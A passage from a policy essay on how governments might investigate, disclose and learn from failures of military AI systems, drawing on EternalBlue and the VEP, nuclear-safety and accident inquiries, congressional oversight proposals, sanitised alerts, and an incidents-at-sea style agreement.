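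The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

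Security experts quoted by Fortune (2017) thought the NSA had acted responsibly by warning Microsoft a month before the leak. They put more of the blame on the Shadow Brokers and on users who had not installed the patch. This is a fair defence of what the agency did after the theft, but Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argues that the NSA seems to have used the VEP only once it could no longer keep the flaw secret. An earlier warning would have given hospitals years instead of two months to install the patch. But the NSA may have gained valuable intelligence in those years, and outsiders cannot weigh it against the damage.

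EternalBlue also shows that closely held secrets can leak. Anyone who stole a central file of military AI failures would have a list of the systems' weaknesses. The Pentagon would have to protect any such file carefully and might do better to keep the most dangerous details elsewhere.

The longer a government keeps a flaw secret, the more likely it is that somebody else will find it. In 2017 RAND, a research institute, studied more than 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of them within a year. AI may have raised that rate. In April 2026 Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten other people had already reported it in the previous six weeks. This is only one example, but if the pattern is common, the case for keeping flaws secret has become weaker. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the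 process has to change because AI is finding so many more flaws.

The VEP would cover only some failures of military AI. A targeting aid that an enemy can fool by painting a pattern on a truck clearly has an exploitable weakness, but an occasional random error, such as mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher, might not fit the VEP's definition of a vulnerability. The official who would receive AI incident reports under the House proposal could use the VEP's procedure for both kinds of failure, with disclosure to other users as the default, a deadline, and a vote for people who don't run the programme.

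### Inquiries with access to secrets

Several governments have let people from outside a military programme examine a failure in detail and then publish what they could.

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with security clearances to study whether American nuclear weapons could explode by accident. Sidney Drell of Stanford led the panel, which included John Foster, a former head of a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate. They could not order changes, but they could examine classified evidence and question the weapons laboratories. New computer simulations had shown that the danger of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater for some warheads than experts had believed.

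The panel published an unclassified report that December. It named weapons that worried its members, including a missile carried by bombers and a warhead for Trident submarines, without revealing their designs. It recommended explosives that are much harder to set off in a fire or a crash.

The results were mixed. The Pentagon had already taken the missile off bombers on alert in June, after the laboratories' directors raised concerns and the press reported them, so the panel didn't bring about that change. The Navy kept the Trident warhead, which is still in service with the older type of explosive. The panel's main weakness was that it was temporary. Once it had reported, its members had no right to check what anyone did about their advice. SUBSAFE's auditors, by contrast, return to the shipyards year after year.

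The Dutch Safety Board is a permanent body, independent of the defence ministry, that investigates both military and civilian accidents. Its investigators can enter premises and demand documents, and courts may not use witnesses' statements to the board as evidence. On 6 July 2016 a mortar shell exploded during a Dutch training exercise in Mali, killing two soldiers and seriously injuring a third.

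The board reported in September 2017 that moisture could get into the shell's fuze and, together with heat, make the explosive unstable. The ministry had skipped important safety checks when it bought the shells in a hurry through the United States in 2006, and had later stored them in the heat. The board published these findings while Dutch troops were still in Mali. The defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, resigned within a week, and the head of the armed forces also stepped down. The Netherlands set up a separate safety inspectorate for defence the following year.

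An enemy could do little with the news that an old shell was faulty, so the board's task was easier than it would be with a targeting aid. The resignations showed that an outside inquiry can make ministers take safety seriously, but other officials may have concluded from them that it is dangerous to allow one.

Britain's military accident investigators work inside the Ministry of Defence, so they can handle secret material. The Defence Accident Investigation Branch sends specialists to serious accidents involving any of the armed services. It belongs to the Defence Safety Authority. The head of the authority reports separately from the commanders who operate the equipment, and can order a formal inquiry with the power to compel witnesses. The ministry usually publishes a redacted report.

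In November 2021 a British F-35 failed to gain enough speed on take-off from an aircraft carrier and fell into the Mediterranean. The pilot ejected safely. The published inquiry found that a protective cover left in the engine's air intake had probably caused the accident, and it criticised how the squadron tracked such covers. Other countries that fly the F-35 could use that lesson, even though parts of the report are blacked out. The Pentagon has released nothing comparable from GAO's latest review of the same aircraft.

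The British arrangement depends on trust within the ministry, which chooses what to black out and is also responsible for carrying out most of the recommendations. The Watchkeeper crashes showed that publishing reports does not guarantee a reliable aircraft. A similar body for AI would also need people who can read model logs and reproduce a failure, and it might have to negotiate with the developer for access to the model.

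### Proposals for military AI

Deeks assumes that the public will never see most of what happens inside the double black box, so she looks for other people who can check it. In *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, Handrinos (2026) writes that Deeks would have Congress require the president to approve high-risk uses of national security AI, much as it does for covert operations. Deeks also wants reports to Congress and a permanent board of experts with access to classified information. Government lawyers, technology companies and allies could each notice things that others miss. "None of them is perfect, none provides comprehensive oversight," she said of these groups.

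Patel points out that a covert operation is a single event that Congress can ask about, but an AI system may run in the background all day. Legislators would have to decide which of its millions of outputs they want to hear about. She also doubts that companies will restrain the government while they are urging it to buy more AI.

The expert board would be the most useful part for learning from failures, because its members could compare incidents in different compartments. But such a body can be fragile. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, on which it is modelled, has lacked enough members to act formally since President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025. Patel offers a more encouraging precedent for releasing some of what insiders learn. Congress requires the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and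 the redacted versions have helped the public understand how surveillance programmes work and whether agencies follow the rules.

A quicker remedy is a sanitised alert, which tells other users what to do without describing the whole failure. Civilian cybersecurity is moving in this direction. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House set up in 2026 to collect flaws found by AI, check them, and pass them to software makers and operators of essential services. The Pentagon is one of the three government bodies that run it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a similar clearinghouse for dangerous abilities in AI models, to give defenders time to prepare before the public heard about them.

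Gold Eagle is too new to have much of a record. Experts consulted by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government had promised too much, although Gold Eagle might help organisations decide what to repair first. The greater danger for the military is an alert so vague that nobody can act on it. In 1991 the Army warned Patriot crews about "very long" run times without telling them that 20 hours was too long. An alert about an AI system should include a limit that users can follow, such as not relying on the system at night, even if the reason stays secret.

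Governments can also delay a report instead of withholding it for good. A fixed release date is simple but arbitrary, since some faults take a month to repair and others ten years. It would be better to tie release to the repair, as in the drone example, and to have someone outside the programme review any extension every year. But officials may never get round to it. An Air Force notice cited by Lawrence put the Pentagon's backlog of paper records at roughly 140 million pages. The Pentagon's trial of AI for classification might speed this up, though Wallin warns that it could also make mistakes faster. AI developers replace their models so often that a report delayed for several years might describe a model nobody uses any more.

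Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, have proposed sharing some information even with adversaries. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), they suggest an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies stopped certain dangerous manoeuvres and met every year to discuss encounters that had gone wrong. The proposed agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near each other, so that a strange movement by a drone is less likely to start a fight.

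The 1972 agreement worked partly because the meetings were private. Naval officers could complain to each other about a near collision without either government having to defend itself in public, and neither side had to reveal how its ships worked. A Soviet captain who steered too close could receive new orders the next day, but a government whose drone behaves dangerously might not know why. Even if it did, it would be very unlikely to explain the software to a rival. It could also blame a deliberate provocation on a malfunction, and the other side would have no way to check without the drone's logs.
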